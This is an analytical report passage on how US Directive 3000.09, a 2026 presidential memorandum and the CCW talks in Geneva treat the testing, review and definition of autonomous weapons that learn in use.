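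The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including tests against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires more testing. Regression tests, automated where feasible, must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The weapon must also go through evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The directive does not forbid a weapon that learns in use, but it makes one almost impossible to operate, because the weapon would need a new evaluation each time its behaviour changed.

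The U.S. Department of Defense also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless the weapons qualify for specific exemptions. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fundamentally change what its design requires. This rule is more precise than Article 36, but officials still have to judge how much difference is enough, and many small updates could add up to a large change without any single update requiring a new review.

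Lawfare considered the 2023 revision a clarification rather than a substantive change. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements but objected that officials could still waive the senior review in certain cases and that key terms remained ambiguous.

The United States promoted a looser standard abroad. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that the critical safety features of self-learning and continuously updating systems have not degraded. The declaration is not legally binding. Monitoring is also weaker than the directive's repeated tests, because it may reveal the loss of a safety feature only after the weapon has gone into use without it.

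The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive by 3 September, with annual reviews to follow. The new text had not been published by the end of September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. There seems to be no later report of its publication, so nobody outside the government can say what it changes or whether the Pentagon has finished it.

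The memorandum indicates some of what the new text must contain, including that AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Completing 2,995 trials without failure is evidence of reliability but little evidence of robustness, which a robot needs once the opponent has changed the conditions. The memorandum also orders the government to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without federal knowledge and approval. A contractor could then no longer send out retrained models on its own authority, although the text does not define "materially".

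Adevărul reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day of UN talks in early September getting safeguards removed from a draft on autonomous weapons. These included requirements that such weapons operate predictably and safely, and that a person verify targets identified by AI before anyone attacks them. Several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of the 2023 directive, so the Pentagon may want to leave them out of the new directive too, but that is a guess based on the government's conduct abroad.

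Some senators want to keep the existing tests. In 2026, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the defence bill would write some of the directive's testing protocols for fully autonomous weapons into law and make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. If the bill passes in that form, the Pentagon could not abolish those protocols by rewriting its own directive. The bill does not specify what human judgement over a weapon would involve.

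### Whether learning should define the weapon

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. China has treated learning as part of what makes a weapon autonomous. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it listed five basic characteristics of autonomous weapons: lethality, full autonomy, no means of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

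A ban on weapons with all five characteristics on the Chinese list would require its supporters to give up very little. An army has no use for a weapon that it can't stop, so hardly anyone would build one. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia chose its own target, but they did not report that it learned in flight, so the ban would not cover it. The ban also would not cover any weapon with a frozen model, however often its owner replaced the model.

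Anews reports that the ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the others. A weapon that changed its own targeting in use would be an obvious candidate for the ban on unpredictable weapons, but a frozen network that nobody understands well enough to predict might qualify too. A rule based on effects fits the danger better than one based on whether a weapon changes in use, because surprising behaviour is just as dangerous to people nearby if it was present when the weapon left the factory. It is also harder to apply, because states would have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much, whereas inspectors can find out whether a weapon's parameters change in use.

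Lundgren and Wood want learning left out of the basic definition for a different reason. They think a definition should not settle the debate it is meant to start. In their view, the law already prohibits weapons that learn in use, so a definition that required such learning would make every autonomous weapon illegal and leave nothing to discuss. They also criticise definitions so narrow that a government can truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons, and cite an earlier British definition as an example. Their own definition covers machine-based weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A treaty could then add learning as an extra term to ban only the weapons that learn in use.

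The paper mainly criticizes a 2022 definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, but the criticism does not fully apply. As quoted in the paper, the definition requires a weapon to change its internal states and adds that it "may also" be able to change its own rules. A Bayes filter changes its internal state with every sensor reading while its rules stay fixed, so a weapon with frozen rules could meet the definition and still be reviewable. The general point still holds, and it is a stronger objection to China's list than to the philosophers' definition.

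Governments have moved towards a definition that does not include learning. They agreed on basic elements in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The agreed wording that Lundgren and Wood quote refers to identifying, selecting and engaging a target without an operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

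More than 120 countries took part in the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Nearly 100 of them pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). CCW members decide by consensus, so the minority could block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

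They agreed instead that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations the month before in a vote of a General Assembly committee. Mother Jones called the outcome a failure.

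Both judgements are partly right. After more than ten years of discussion, the states have agreed for the first time to work out an instrument. But if drone designs keep changing every six weeks, about 17 generations will pass before the experts have to report. The experts could restore the requirement of predictable operation to the text, which would limit learning weapons more than any definition would, but the United States or Russia could again refuse to accept it.
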